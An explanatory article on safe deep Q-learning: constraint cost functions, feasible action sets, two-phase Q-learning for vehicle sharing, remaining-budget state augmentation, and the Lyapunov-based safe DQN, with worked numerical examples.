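# Safe deep Q-learning with learned constraint costs and feasible action sets

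## Constrained decision problems and the set of safe actions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts its later choices. Safe reinforcement learning adds rules that the agent must follow while it pursues a high score, such as not hitting other cars or not damaging a robot's joints. One family of safe methods builds on Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989. In these methods, the agent learns to predict both how much reward an action will bring and how much rule-breaking will follow from it. It then chooses only from actions whose predicted rule-breaking is low enough.

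### Q-learning and deep Q-networks

The usual model of the agent's problem is a Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state $s$. The agent picks an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy is a rule for picking actions in every state. The agent multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of discounted rewards.

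Q-learning finds such a policy without a model of the environment. The agent keeps a reward Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. In the tabular version this is literally a table, with one entry for each pair of state and action. After every step the agent changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\,\big]$$

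The expression in square brackets is the update target, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves towards it. The temporal-difference (TD) error is the target minus the old entry. Suppose the old entry is 4, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 10, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The target is then 10, the TD error is 6, and the entry rises to 7.

The maximum in the target runs over all actions in the next state, regardless of which one the agent takes. The agent can therefore learn the value of the greedy action, the one with the highest estimate, while choosing its actions in some other way. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the true optimal values with probability 1, given bounded rewards and suitably shrinking learning rates. Their proof also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely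 often, which causes problems later.

A table is unworkable when the state is a camera image, so the deep Q-network (DQN) replaces it with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one value per action. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained such networks on seven video games from raw pixels. Their agent stored its recent experience in a replay buffer covering the last million frames, and trained on random batches of 32 stored steps. Successive frames of a game are very similar, and a small change in the policy can change which states the agent sees next. Sampling randomly from a long history reduces both effects. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, on the 2015 version of DQN, reports that performance deteriorated severely when the team disabled replay.

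The 2015 version also has a target network, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, describe as a copy of the main network that stays frozen between periodic refreshes. With $\theta^-$ for the frozen parameters, the update target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b;\theta^-)$$

Between target network updates, DQN fits its Q-network to fixed targets, which makes training what *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) calls a sequence of supervised regression problems.

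Taking the maximum over estimated values favors actions that the network overrates. If ten actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by 9/11, or about 0.82, on average. Van Hasselt and colleagues found large overestimates of this kind in DQN and reduced them with Double DQN, in which the main network selects the next action and the target network estimates its value. A safety test on estimated costs is prone to the opposite error, because the actions that pass will include those whose costs the network underestimates.

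### Why random exploration offers no protection

An agent that always takes the greedy action may never discover a better one. The standard remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the greedy action otherwise. Mnih and colleagues started $\epsilon$ at 1, lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames, and held it there.

The random draw does not use anything the agent has learned. If a state has four actions, one of them ruinous, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, a uniform draw makes the agent take the ruinous action on 2.5 per cent of its visits, even when that action has by far the lowest $Q$-value. After 100 visits, the chance that it has done so at least once is about 92 per cent. Greedy choices are also unsafe early in training. A new DQN, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it, starts with random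 values close to zero and an empty replay memory, so its first greedy actions are arbitrary too and, in a video game, may lose a life.

### Constraints and their costs

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), each step produces a reward and an immediate constraint cost $c$, which is zero if the step breaks no rule and positive if it does. The definition in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) also includes a cost budget $d_0$, an upper bound on the expected total of these costs over an episode. The agent must find the best policy that stays within the budget.

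The agent can learn future costs just as it learns future rewards. The constraint Q-function, $D(s,a)$, estimates the total constraint cost that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Kuang (2020), in *Sample Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keeps a function of this kind beside $Q$, with a recursion of the same shape. A typical update is

$$D(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,D(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,c + \gamma_c\, D(s',a')\,\big]$$

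where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs and $a'$ is the action that the agent's current policy would take next. There is no maximum over $D$ here. The agent picks $a'$ for its reward, and $D$ records what that choice will cost.

"Safe" can mean several things in this setting. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common formulations, and most of the differences that matter here fall between three:

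- a budget on expected total cost: $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t c_t\big] \le d_0$
- a limit on the probability of failure: $\Pr(c_t > 0 \text{ at some step}) \le \delta$
- a ban on any violation: $c_t = 0$ at every step, with probability 1

The budget is the most common constraint and the weakest for a single episode. It limits the expected cost, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses it, states that an individual run may still exceed the budget. The expected cost also doesn't show how often a policy fails. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a forbidden zone. One policy enters the zone in one episode out of fifty and stays for fifty steps, while another enters it for one step in every episode. Both have an expected cost of 1, although the first fails in only 2 per cent of episodes.

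A tight enough budget does limit the probability of failure. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so an undiscounted budget of 0.05 keeps the probability of failure at or below 5 per cent. But that budget is cautious enough to also rule out the first robot, which fails only 2 per cent of the time. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also treat the two kinds of constraint as related but not equivalent in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if violations have probability zero. A zero budget, a zero failure limit and a ban therefore all allow the same policies.

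Problems also differ in when the constraint must hold. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses problems in which it must hold almost surely, even during training. Most work requires less. Wachi and colleagues list 17 works on online learning under the expected budget, one of which guarantees safety during training. Most of the works they list under a per-step ban do guarantee it, though a stricter constraint usually means less reward.

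### The feasible action set and where it binds

With $D$ in hand, the agent can sort its actions. The feasible action set in a state contains those whose estimated constraint cost is within a limit $\ell$:

$$F(s) = \{\,a : D(s,a) \le \ell\,\}$$

If there are several constraints, an action must satisfy all of them. If the budget is zero, the limit is zero. A positive budget is harder to handle because it covers a whole episode, while the agent needs a limit for each state. Wachi and colleagues describe one way to handle this, which is to track the remaining budget. An agent that may incur a total cost of 3 and has already incurred 2 stays within budget on that run if its remaining steps add no more than 1.

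The set can restrict a Q-learning agent in three places. It can restrict the exploratory action, so that the agent draws its random actions from $F(s)$ and not from the full list. It can restrict the greedy action, which becomes the highest-valued member of $F(s)$. And it can restrict the maximum inside the update target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b \in F(s')} Q(s',b)$$

A designer can apply each restriction separately. Restricting exploration matters only while the agent is gathering data, whereas restricting the greedy action also governs the trained agent. The restriction inside the target changes what $Q$ estimates but doesn't directly prevent any action. Without it, $Q$ counts rewards that the agent can reach only through forbidden actions, so the agent may head for a state where the action that made it attractive is forbidden. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) proved in *Deep Constrained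 Q-learning* that restricting only the greedy action can therefore yield a worse policy than the best one the constraints allow.

This construction has two complications. First, the feasible set may be empty, in which case the agent needs a fallback. Kalweit and colleagues, whose agent changes lanes on a simulated motorway, avoid this problem for their safety rule by treating staying in lane as always safe. Second, an error in either $Q$ or $D$ affects the other, because the target for $Q$ depends on $D$ through the feasible set, and the target for $D$ depends on $Q$ through the choice of the next action $a'$.

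### Penalties and multipliers

A simpler approach drops the feasible set and runs ordinary Q-learning on the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a violation. When rewards and costs have the same discount factor, the value of any fixed policy under this reward is exactly $Q - \lambda D$, so existing algorithms need no changes.

The best action then depends on $\lambda$. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 by taking a short cut across a forbidden lawn, at a constraint cost of 1, and 7 by taking the path, at a constraint cost of 0. With $\lambda = 2$ the short cut is worth 8 and the robot crosses the lawn. With $\lambda = 4$ it is worth 6 and the robot keeps to the path. The threshold is 3, but it changes with the reward scale. If both rewards double, the threshold rises to 6, and the robot with $\lambda = 4$ crosses the lawn. A very large $\lambda$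 does not solve the problem if rare violations are unavoidable. If the path carries a 1 per cent chance of a violation and $\lambda$ is 1,000, the path is worth 7 − 10 = −3, and the robot does best to stay at home, which is worth 0.

Kalweit and colleagues found the same trade-off on their simulated motorway. They sampled 50 settings of the weights for a reward penalty and another 50 for a penalty in the network's training loss. The resulting agents either drove fast but often broke the lane-keeping and comfort rules, or broke few rules but drove slowly. Both sets of weights stayed fixed during training, so the result is stronger evidence against hand-tuned weights than against weights that adapt.

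Adaptive prices are the business of the Lagrangian method. It treats $\lambda$ as a Lagrange multiplier, a quantity that the agent learns along with its policy:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t c_t\Big] - d_0\Big)$$

The policy $\pi$ maximises the penalised return, while $\lambda$ rises when the measured cost exceeds the budget and falls when the cost is below it. Nobody has to guess the threshold of 3, but the agent finds it only by exceeding the budget. If the robot has a zero budget, starts at $\lambda = 0$ and adds 0.4 after each violation, it crosses the lawn eight times before the path looks better, even if it knows the exact value of both routes from the start. Chow and colleagues note more generally that the Lagrangian policy is safe only asymptotically, with little guarantee for the policies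 during training, and that the search for the balance point is prone to numerical instability.

Greedy agents can also lose reward when the budget is positive, though not when it is zero. With a budget of 0.5, the robot's best policy is to cross the lawn with probability 0.5, for an average reward of 8.5. A greedy agent always takes the highest-valued feasible action, so it cannot randomize this way and earns only 7.

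### Learning what is unsafe by doing it

A feasible action set is only as accurate as $D$, which the agent learns from experience. If every entry of $D$ starts at zero, the agent treats every action as feasible. In the tabular case, the entry for a harmful action can rise only after the agent has taken that action and incurred its cost, so discovering each dangerous state-action pair takes at least one violation. If the entries start high instead, the feasible set is empty, so the agent tries nothing and never gathers the evidence to correct its estimates. A neural network can generalize to similar states, which may prevent some violations, but it still needs initial data to generalize from.

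The convergence proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. This conflicts with a ban on constraint violations, under which the agent must never try some actions. The agent does not need to know the values of actions it will never take, provided it already has grounds for ruling them out.

Those grounds have to come from outside the learning process. Chow and colleagues assume that the agent starts with a policy that already satisfies the constraint. A more recent guarantee from Mestres and colleagues also depends on the starting policy. With high probability, an agent that starts from a safe policy stays close to the limit throughout training, within a margin set by the bias and sampling error of its estimates. If the agent starts from an unsafe policy, the violation only decays towards that margin. Mestres and colleagues trained their humanoid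 and drone controllers in simulation before putting them on the real machines, so falls during training did not damage any hardware.

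## Learning what is feasible before learning what is best (2015)

Two-phase Q-learning is a tabular algorithm from 2015. The agent learns the lowest constraint cost it can still achieve after each action, and it learns rewards using only the actions for which that cost is zero. The idea of using one learned value to limit the actions considered for another is older.

### Two forerunners

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, gave each policy a list of returns instead of a single number and compared the lists one entry at a time, in a fixed order. Their example is an ass between two plates of food. It must eat enough to survive and, provided it does, should lose as few plates as possible to thieves. The first number in its list is the food eaten, capped at the amount it needs, so all policies that keep it alive tie. The second number, the plates stolen,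 breaks the tie. In their version of Q-learning, the agent optimises the second number only over actions that are best on the first. With constraint cost as the first criterion and reward as the second, this rule gives the restricted maximum over $F(s')$ in the update target.

The cap can make a policy that meets the requirement appear to fail. Suppose the ass needs 2 units of food, and a policy leads with equal probability to a state worth 4 units or to one worth nothing. The average is 2, which is enough. But the recursion caps the 4 at 2 before averaging, so it gives 1. Any policy that passes this test does meet the requirement, but Gábor and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may miss the best solutions.

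Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, used a second value function to estimate risk, the probability of entering an error state, which their agent must keep below a threshold. If entering an error state has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the expected undiscounted cost equals this probability, so the agent can learn it like any other return. The agent maximises a weighted combination of return and risk, and does not use the risk estimate to exclude actions. It starts with all the weight on low risk and shifts it towards return until the risk passes the threshold.

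### The car-sharing problem

*Two Phase Q-learning for Bidding-based Vehicle Sharing* (Chow, Yu and Pavone, 2015) presents an algorithm for a company whose customers pick up a car at one station and leave it at another. Customers bid for rentals, and the company decides which bids to accept. It can also accept negative bids, which means paying a customer to drive a car to an unpopular destination. The state consists of the time, each car's destination and each car's remaining travel time. The reward is the fare income.

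A company that only maximises income will favor short rentals, because a long one ties up a car that a later customer might pay more for. Chow, Yu and Pavone considered this unfair to customers who need a car for longer, so they required a minimum average use of the fleet. With $n$ cars, a horizon of $T$ steps, remaining travel times $\tau_i$ and a target $u$, the immediate constraint cost is

$$c = u - \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tau_i$$

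The expected total of these costs must not exceed zero. Unlike the costs defined earlier, $c$ can be negative, which happens whenever the fleet is busier than the target.

### Phase one: the lowest cost still within reach

The first phase estimates, for each state and action, the lowest expected constraint cost that the agent can achieve from there. The calculation repeatedly applies an operator that turns one estimate of $D$ into the next:

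$$(\mathcal{T}_D D)(s,a) = \max\Big\{B(s),\; c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} D(s',a')\Big\}$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$, and $B(s)$ is a floor, equal to 0 in terminal states and $-\infty$ in all others. There is no discount factor because every episode ends after $T$ steps.

Because of the minimum over $a'$, this $D$ gives the cost of the most cautious continuation, whatever the agent does later. The usual $D$ instead records the cost of the action that the agent's policy would take next. This $D$ therefore does not depend on $Q$, so errors can spread only from $D$ to $Q$.

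With $D^*$ for the final result of phase one, the feasible action set is

$$F(s) = \{\,a : D^*(s,a) = \min_{a'} D^*(s,a') \;\text{ and }\; D^*(s,a) = 0\,\}$$

If every action in the starting state has a positive $D^*$, no deterministic policy satisfies the constraint. Chow, Yu and Pavone consider only deterministic policies, because randomized dispatching could leave the vehicles badly coordinated.

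### Phase two: reward within the feasible set

The second operator is the ordinary one for Q-learning, with the maximum restricted to feasible actions:

$$(\mathcal{T}_Q Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a' \in F(s')} Q(s',a')$$

Some formulas in the paper have a minimum over reward here. This must be a misprint, because the company wants to maximise revenue and the sampled update uses a maximum.

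The company does not know the transition probabilities, so the agent replaces each sum with an average over $N$ sampled next states $s'_1, \dots, s'_N$. The two updates are

$$D_{k+1}(s,a) = D_k(s,a) + \beta_k \Big[\max\Big\{B(s),\, c(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} \min_{a'} D_k(s'_m,a')\Big\} - D_k(s,a)\Big]$$

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = Q_k(s,a) + \alpha_k \Big[r(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} \max_{a' \in F_k(s'_m)} Q_k(s'_m,a') - Q_k(s,a)\Big]$$

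where $F_k$ is the feasible set according to the current $D_k$. Despite the algorithm's name, the phases run side by side, with both tables changing at every iteration. With $N$ above 1, the agent needs several possible outcomes of the same action in the same state, which in practice means a simulator.

### What the convergence proofs require

Chow, Yu and Pavone give a convergence theorem for each of two versions of the algorithm. The synchronous version updates every entry of both tables at each iteration, while the asynchronous version updates only the entries for the state and action the agent has just visited. Under both theorems, the tables converge to their optimal values with probability 1.

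Both also require the learning rates $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ to sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, a standard condition for Q-learning. In addition, $\alpha_k/\beta_k$ must shrink to zero, so that $Q$ learns from a feasible set that has almost settled. The rates $\beta_k = k^{-0.6}$ and $\alpha_k = 1/k$ meet all these conditions. After 100,000 updates, the learning rate for $D$ is 100 times the rate for $Q$.

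The proofs rely on the fixed episode length $T$ instead of a discount factor. The clock in the state makes it possible to weight each error by the number of steps left. Each application of either operator then reduces the largest weighted error to at most $(T-1)/T$ of its previous value, or 5/6 for a six-step episode.

The asynchronous theorem has one more condition, which is that the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The algorithm's own rule for choosing actions conflicts with this. In state $s$ the agent takes

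$$a = \arg\max_{b \in F_k(s)} Q_k(s,b)$$

so it never takes an action outside its current feasible set, and inside the set it takes only the one with the highest estimate. If $D_k(s,a)$ is positive by mistake, the agent avoids $a$ and never makes the update that would correct the mistake.

Chow, Yu and Pavone call the condition standard in the Q-learning literature and suggest that a finite-sample analysis could weaken it. But it is standard for agents that explore, and this rule includes no exploration. Choosing actions at random from the full list would meet the condition, but the agent would deliberately violate constraints. Choosing at random from $F_k(s)$ would avoid actions the agent believes to be unsafe, but would not meet the condition. The synchronous version avoids this conflict because it updates every entry without waiting for the agent to visit it, but it again requires a simulator.

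### Negative costs and the missing clip

The theorem on phase one states that repeated application of $\mathcal{T}_D$ leads, at the starting state, to

$$\min_{\pi}\, \max\Big\{0,\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\Big\}$$

This value is never negative. However, the operator as printed does not clip at zero, because the agent applies it only in non-terminal states, where $B(s) = -\infty$ and taking the maximum with $B(s)$ has no effect. The proof carries $B(s)$ through its induction correctly but then replaces it with 0 at the starting state.

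The difference matters when costs can be negative. Suppose one step remains and the company can choose between two assignments with costs of −0.1 and −0.2. Both satisfy the constraint, but the printed operator gives them $D$-values of −0.1 and −0.2. Since neither value is zero, the feasible set is empty.

Setting $B(s)$ to 0 everywhere causes a different error. Suppose the first step has a cost of 0.2 and the second can have a cost of −0.2. The total is then 0, which is permitted. But the clip raises the −0.2 to 0 before the agent adds them, so the first action gets a $D$-value of 0.2 and fails. The cap in the recursion of Gábor and colleagues excludes good policies in much the same way.

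A third option is to leave $D$ unclipped and accept any action with $D \le 0$. The first action then passes, on the assumption that the company will make up the 0.2 in the second step. But an assignment with a cost of 0 also passes in the second step. If it has a higher reward, the agent chooses it and finishes 0.2 over the limit.

These problems do not arise when costs are never negative, because the expected total is then at least zero. The usual safety rules meet this condition but the car-sharing constraint does not, so the proof does not support the application for which Chow, Yu and Pavone designed the algorithm.

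### Revenue and vehicle use in simulation

Chow, Yu and Pavone tested the algorithm on a simulated system with 15 vehicles, 5 stations and a horizon of 6 hours. The constraint required an average use of at least 2.5 hours per vehicle. They compared four methods over 1,000 random trials:

| Method | Average use per vehicle | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without the constraint | 1.7 hours | highest |
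| Two-phase Q-learning | over 2.5 hours | 20% lower |
| Q-learning with a Lagrange multiplier | over 2.5 hours | 20% lower |
| Q-learning with a fixed penalty | 2.73 hours | 28% lower |

The fixed penalty did worst, even though its weight was chosen by grid search to earn the most revenue within the constraint. It kept the cars busier than necessary, which reduced revenue. Two-phase Q-learning and the Lagrangian method performed equally well in the end, so the advantage of two-phase Q-learning in this experiment was that it converged in fewer iterations. The usage figures are averages over trials, so they do not show how often a single day fell short of the target. The test as printed, $D = 0$, would reject assignments that exceed the target, so the simulations presumably used a looser one.

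Choosing an action took a lot of computation. Each action assigns every car at once, so the agent had to solve an integer optimisation problem at each iteration. Chow, Yu and Pavone could handle up to 50 vehicles, 20 stations and 12 hours, and suggested approximating the tables with learned functions to solve larger problems.

Kandel and Moura (2020) based a deep method on this algorithm in *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning*. They object that the original algorithm's agent must still experience unsafe states before it can avoid them, and they describe the algorithm as sensitive to noise and limited to deterministic decision processes. The last criticism is too harsh, because although the policies are deterministic, customer demand is random and the proofs allow for random transitions.

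Sensitivity to noise is a problem because the test requires $D$ to be exactly zero. In a table, the entry for a harmless action stays at exactly zero if all entries start at zero and the costs are non-negative and observed without error. A neural network's output is almost never exactly zero, so a deep version needs a tolerance.

### When feasible actions combine

With non-negative costs and a zero budget, the agent can choose freely from $F(s)$ at every step. If $D^*(s,a) = 0$, the immediate cost and the expected future cost must both be zero, since neither can be negative. Every possible next state must then have at least one action with $D^* = 0$. The agent therefore incurs no cost and never reaches a state with an empty feasible set, whichever of these actions it chooses. Phase one assumes that the agent will act cautiously later, and the restriction in phase two ensures that it does.

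This argument fails when the budget is positive. Suppose the budget is 1 and the agent makes two decisions. Each time, it can take a safe action, with a reward of 1 and no cost, or a risky action, with a cost of 1. The risky action has a reward of 8 at the first decision and 5 at the second.

If the test is $D^* \le 1$, the first risky action passes, because the agent could take only safe actions afterwards and finish with a total cost of 1. The second also passes, because its own cost is 1 and the test does not include earlier costs. The agent takes both, earning 13 at a cost of 2, which is twice the budget.

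Using the cost of the agent's actual policy for $D$ keeps the total within the budget here but loses reward. The second risky action still passes, and the agent prefers it to the safe one, so the first risky action has a $D$-value of 2 and fails. The agent plays safe first and takes the risk second, earning 1 + 5 = 6. The best plan within the budget takes the first risk and then plays safe, earning 9.

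A policy that depends only on the state could follow that plan, because the two decisions are made in different states. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) proved that such policies are not enough in general when the limit must hold with probability 1. In their counterexample, the agent makes all its decisions in a single state. Going left brings a reward and one unit of damage and returns the agent to that state, while going right ends the episode. If the agent may suffer at most $\Delta$ units of damage, it should go left $\Delta$ times and then right. A policy that depends only on the state cannot take past damage into account, so if it goes left with any positive probability, it has some chance of doing so more than $\Delta$ times. To satisfy the limit, it must always go right, which earns the least reward.

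### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

Castellano and colleagues analyzed a remedy that makes the remaining budget $k$ part of the state. The budget starts at $\Delta$, falls by one with each unit of damage, and must never drop below zero. If only a step that takes $k$ below zero counts as a violation, the enlarged problem has non-negative costs and a zero budget, so feasible actions can again be combined freely. They proved that the enlarged problem is equivalent to the original and that a policy depending only on $(s,k)$ can match the return of any feasible policy that uses the whole history.

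To decide which actions are feasible, the agent needs the smallest budget with which it can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be certain of staying within the limit:

$$k^*(s,a) = \max_{s' :\, P(s' \mid s,a) > 0} \Big[\mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k^*(s',a')\Big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}_d$ is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 if it cannot. The recursion resembles the one in phase one, but it uses the worst possible next state instead of the average over next states. If an action is equally likely to lead to two units of unavoidable damage or to none, $D^*$ is 1 but $k^*$ is 2. The agent may take $a$ in $(s,k)$ only if $k^*(s,a) \le k$.

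In the example with two decisions, the agent starts with $k = 1$. The first risky action uses up the budget and rules out the second, so it is worth 8 + 1 = 9. The safe action preserves the budget for the second risk, so it is worth 1 + 5 = 6. The reward Q-function now distinguishes these cases because it takes $k$ as an input, so the greedy agent takes the first risk and earns 9. The table for $k^*$ does not have to grow, because the agent only compares $k$ with its entries.

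Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, brought the same idea to deep reinforcement learning. Their agent observes a remaining budget $z$, which starts at the full budget $d_0$ and changes at each step by

$$z' = \frac{z - c}{\gamma_c}$$

The division accounts for discounting. With a budget of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a first cost of 0.5, the agent has 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, left for the next step. A second cost of 0.5 fits within this, and the discounted total is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. Because costs are never negative, a budget that falls below zero can never recover, so keeping the total within the budget is the same as keeping $z$ at or above zero at every step.

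Sootla and colleagues replace the normal reward with a penalty at every step once $z$ is negative, rather than filtering actions. An infinite penalty would enforce the limit exactly, but training requires a large finite one, so the solution is approximate. The change affects only the environment, so it works with any standard learning algorithm. The starting value of $z$ is the budget, so training with random starting values produces one policy that works for a range of budgets.

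The extra variable enlarges the state space. Geibel (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, tested a tabular version that rounds the accumulated cost to one of $N$ intervals. With discounted costs, the table also had to record the time step, so the number of states grew by a factor of $NT$, where $T$ is the number of steps. With 20 intervals and 30 steps, 50 states become 30,000. On random problems with 2 to 50 states, this version performed worst of the four methods tested, which Geibel attributed to the larger state space and the rounding.

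Those results count against coarse tables more than against the idea. The rescaled budget of Sootla and colleagues needs no time index, and a neural network can take it as an input without rounding. But representation is only part of the difficulty. McMahan and Zhu (2024) used accumulated cost in the same way for constraints that must hold at every step, and *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) notes that the pair obtained hardness results as well as algorithms.

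A hard limit on the remaining budget is also stricter than a limit on expected cost. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a cost limit of 4, in which some routes earn 8 at a cost of 5 and another earns 3 at a cost of 3. An agent that must stay within the limit on every run can take only the route that costs 3, so it earns 3. If the limit applies to the average, the agent can split its runs evenly between that route and one that costs 5, for an expected cost of 4 and an expected reward of 5.5. The paper's method therefore keeps the accumulated cost in the state but adjusts the penalty for exceeding the limit, so that the agent can exceed it on some runs. The Lyapunov method of 2018 keeps the original state and derives a cost limit for each state from a policy that is already safe.

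## Cost budgets and the Lyapunov-based safe DQN (2018)

Safe DQN is a deep Q-learning method for problems with a positive cost budget. Chow and colleagues built it on a test that the agent applies in each state without tracking the costs it has already incurred. The test compares the agent's policy with a baseline policy that already satisfies the budget. If the agent's policy passes the test in every state, its expected total cost is within the budget.

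### From one budget to a test in every state

Lyapunov functions come from control theory, where engineers use them to prove that a system is stable. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that, much like stored energy, decreases as the system runs. Most of the earlier safe-learning work described in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) applies these functions to physical systems whose equations of motion have a particular form. Chow and colleagues applied them to CMDPs, where the number is an upper bound on future constraint cost.

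Let $\pi_B(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the baseline takes action $a$ in state $s$. A non-negative function $L$ that is zero at the end of the episode is a Lyapunov function if $L(s_0) \le d_0$ in the starting state and, in every state before the end,

$$\sum_a \pi_B(a \mid s)\Big[c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,L(s')\Big] \le L(s)$$

The left side is the expected cost of one step under the baseline plus the expected value of $L$ afterwards. So, on average, $L$ falls by at least the cost of each step.

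The local test for a new policy $\pi$ is the same inequality with $\pi$ in place of $\pi_B$. Suppose $\pi$ passes in every state. In the starting state, the test says that the expected first cost plus the expected value of $L(s_1)$ is at most $L(s_0)$. In the next state, it says that $L(s_1)$ is at least the expected second cost plus the expected value of $L(s_2)$. Substituting one inequality into the other, and continuing to the end of the episode, gives

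$$d_0 \ge L(s_0) \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[c_0 + L(s_1)] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[c_0 + c_1 + L(s_2)] \ge \dots \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]$$

The last step holds because $L$ is zero when the episode ends.

### Sharing out the unspent budget

The simplest Lyapunov function is the baseline's expected future cost, $D_B(s)$, but it rules out any policy with a higher expected cost than the baseline. If the baseline's expected cost is 2 and the budget is 5, the other 3 units go unused.

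To make them available, Chow and colleagues add an auxiliary cost $\epsilon$ to every step when they calculate $L$. (This $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with the one in epsilon-greedy exploration.) With $T_B(s)$ for the expected number of steps left under the baseline,

$$L(s) = D_B(s) + \epsilon\, T_B(s)$$

Since $L(s_0)$ must not exceed $d_0$, the largest possible constant is

$$\epsilon = \frac{d_0 - D_B(s_0)}{T_B(s_0)}$$

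This is the unspent budget divided by the expected length of the episode. If the baseline costs 2 and takes 60 steps on average, a budget of 5 gives $\epsilon = 3/60 = 0.05$.

The test is easier to read in terms of single actions. Let $D_B(s,a)$ and $T_B(s,a)$ be the expected cost and number of steps if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows the baseline, and let $L(s,a) = D_B(s,a) + \epsilon\, T_B(s,a)$. The right side of the test, $L(s)$, is the average of $L(s,a)$ under the baseline. The left side is the average under the new policy minus $\epsilon$, because it includes the real cost of the current step but not the auxiliary one. Rearranging gives

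$$\sum_a \big[\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_B(a \mid s)\big]\,L(s,a) \le \epsilon$$

In each state, the new policy may therefore be worse than the baseline by up to $\epsilon$. Both extra steps and extra costs increase $L(s,a)$. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, a 10-step detour adds 0.5 even if it breaks no rule. Without this penalty on steps, the agent could increase its total allowance by making the episode longer.

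The earlier two-decision example illustrates the test. The budget is 1. A safe action earns 1 at no cost, while a risky action costs 1 and earns 8 at the first decision or 5 at the second. If the baseline always plays safe, it costs nothing and takes two steps, so $\epsilon = 1/2$. In each state, the risky action has an $L$-value 1 higher than the safe one, so the policy may take it with probability at most 0.5. Taking it with probability 0.5 at both decisions gives an expected cost of 1 and an expected reward of 4.5 + 3 = 7.5.

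This policy stays within the budget, but the best one earns 9 by taking only the first risk. The constant $\epsilon$ divides the budget evenly over time, whatever the rewards are. An allowance of 1 at the first decision and 0 at the second would have given 9. Repeating the procedure doesn't help, because the new baseline uses the entire budget, so the new $\epsilon$ is zero and the policy still earns 7.5.

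Chow and colleagues also consider an auxiliary cost that varies from state to state, and choose the values with the largest sum. This rule ignores rewards too, and gives the entire surplus to the state that the baseline visits least. With a surplus of 1, if the baseline visits that state once in a hundred episodes, the state would receive an allowance of 100.

### Action probabilities instead of a list of actions

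The test applies to an average over actions, so it cannot classify individual actions as allowed or forbidden. In the example, a rule that admitted only actions within 0.5 of the baseline would exclude the risky action, although the agent can safely take it half the time. How often the agent may take one action also depends on the others. If some action has a lower cost than the baseline's usual choice, the policy can take it part of the time, which leaves room in the budget for a higher-cost action. The feasible set in each state is therefore a set of probability distributions over actions.

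To find the best distribution, the agent solves a small linear program, which is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

$$\max_{\pi(\cdot \mid s)}\; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \big[\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_B(a \mid s)\big]\,L(s,a) \le \epsilon$$

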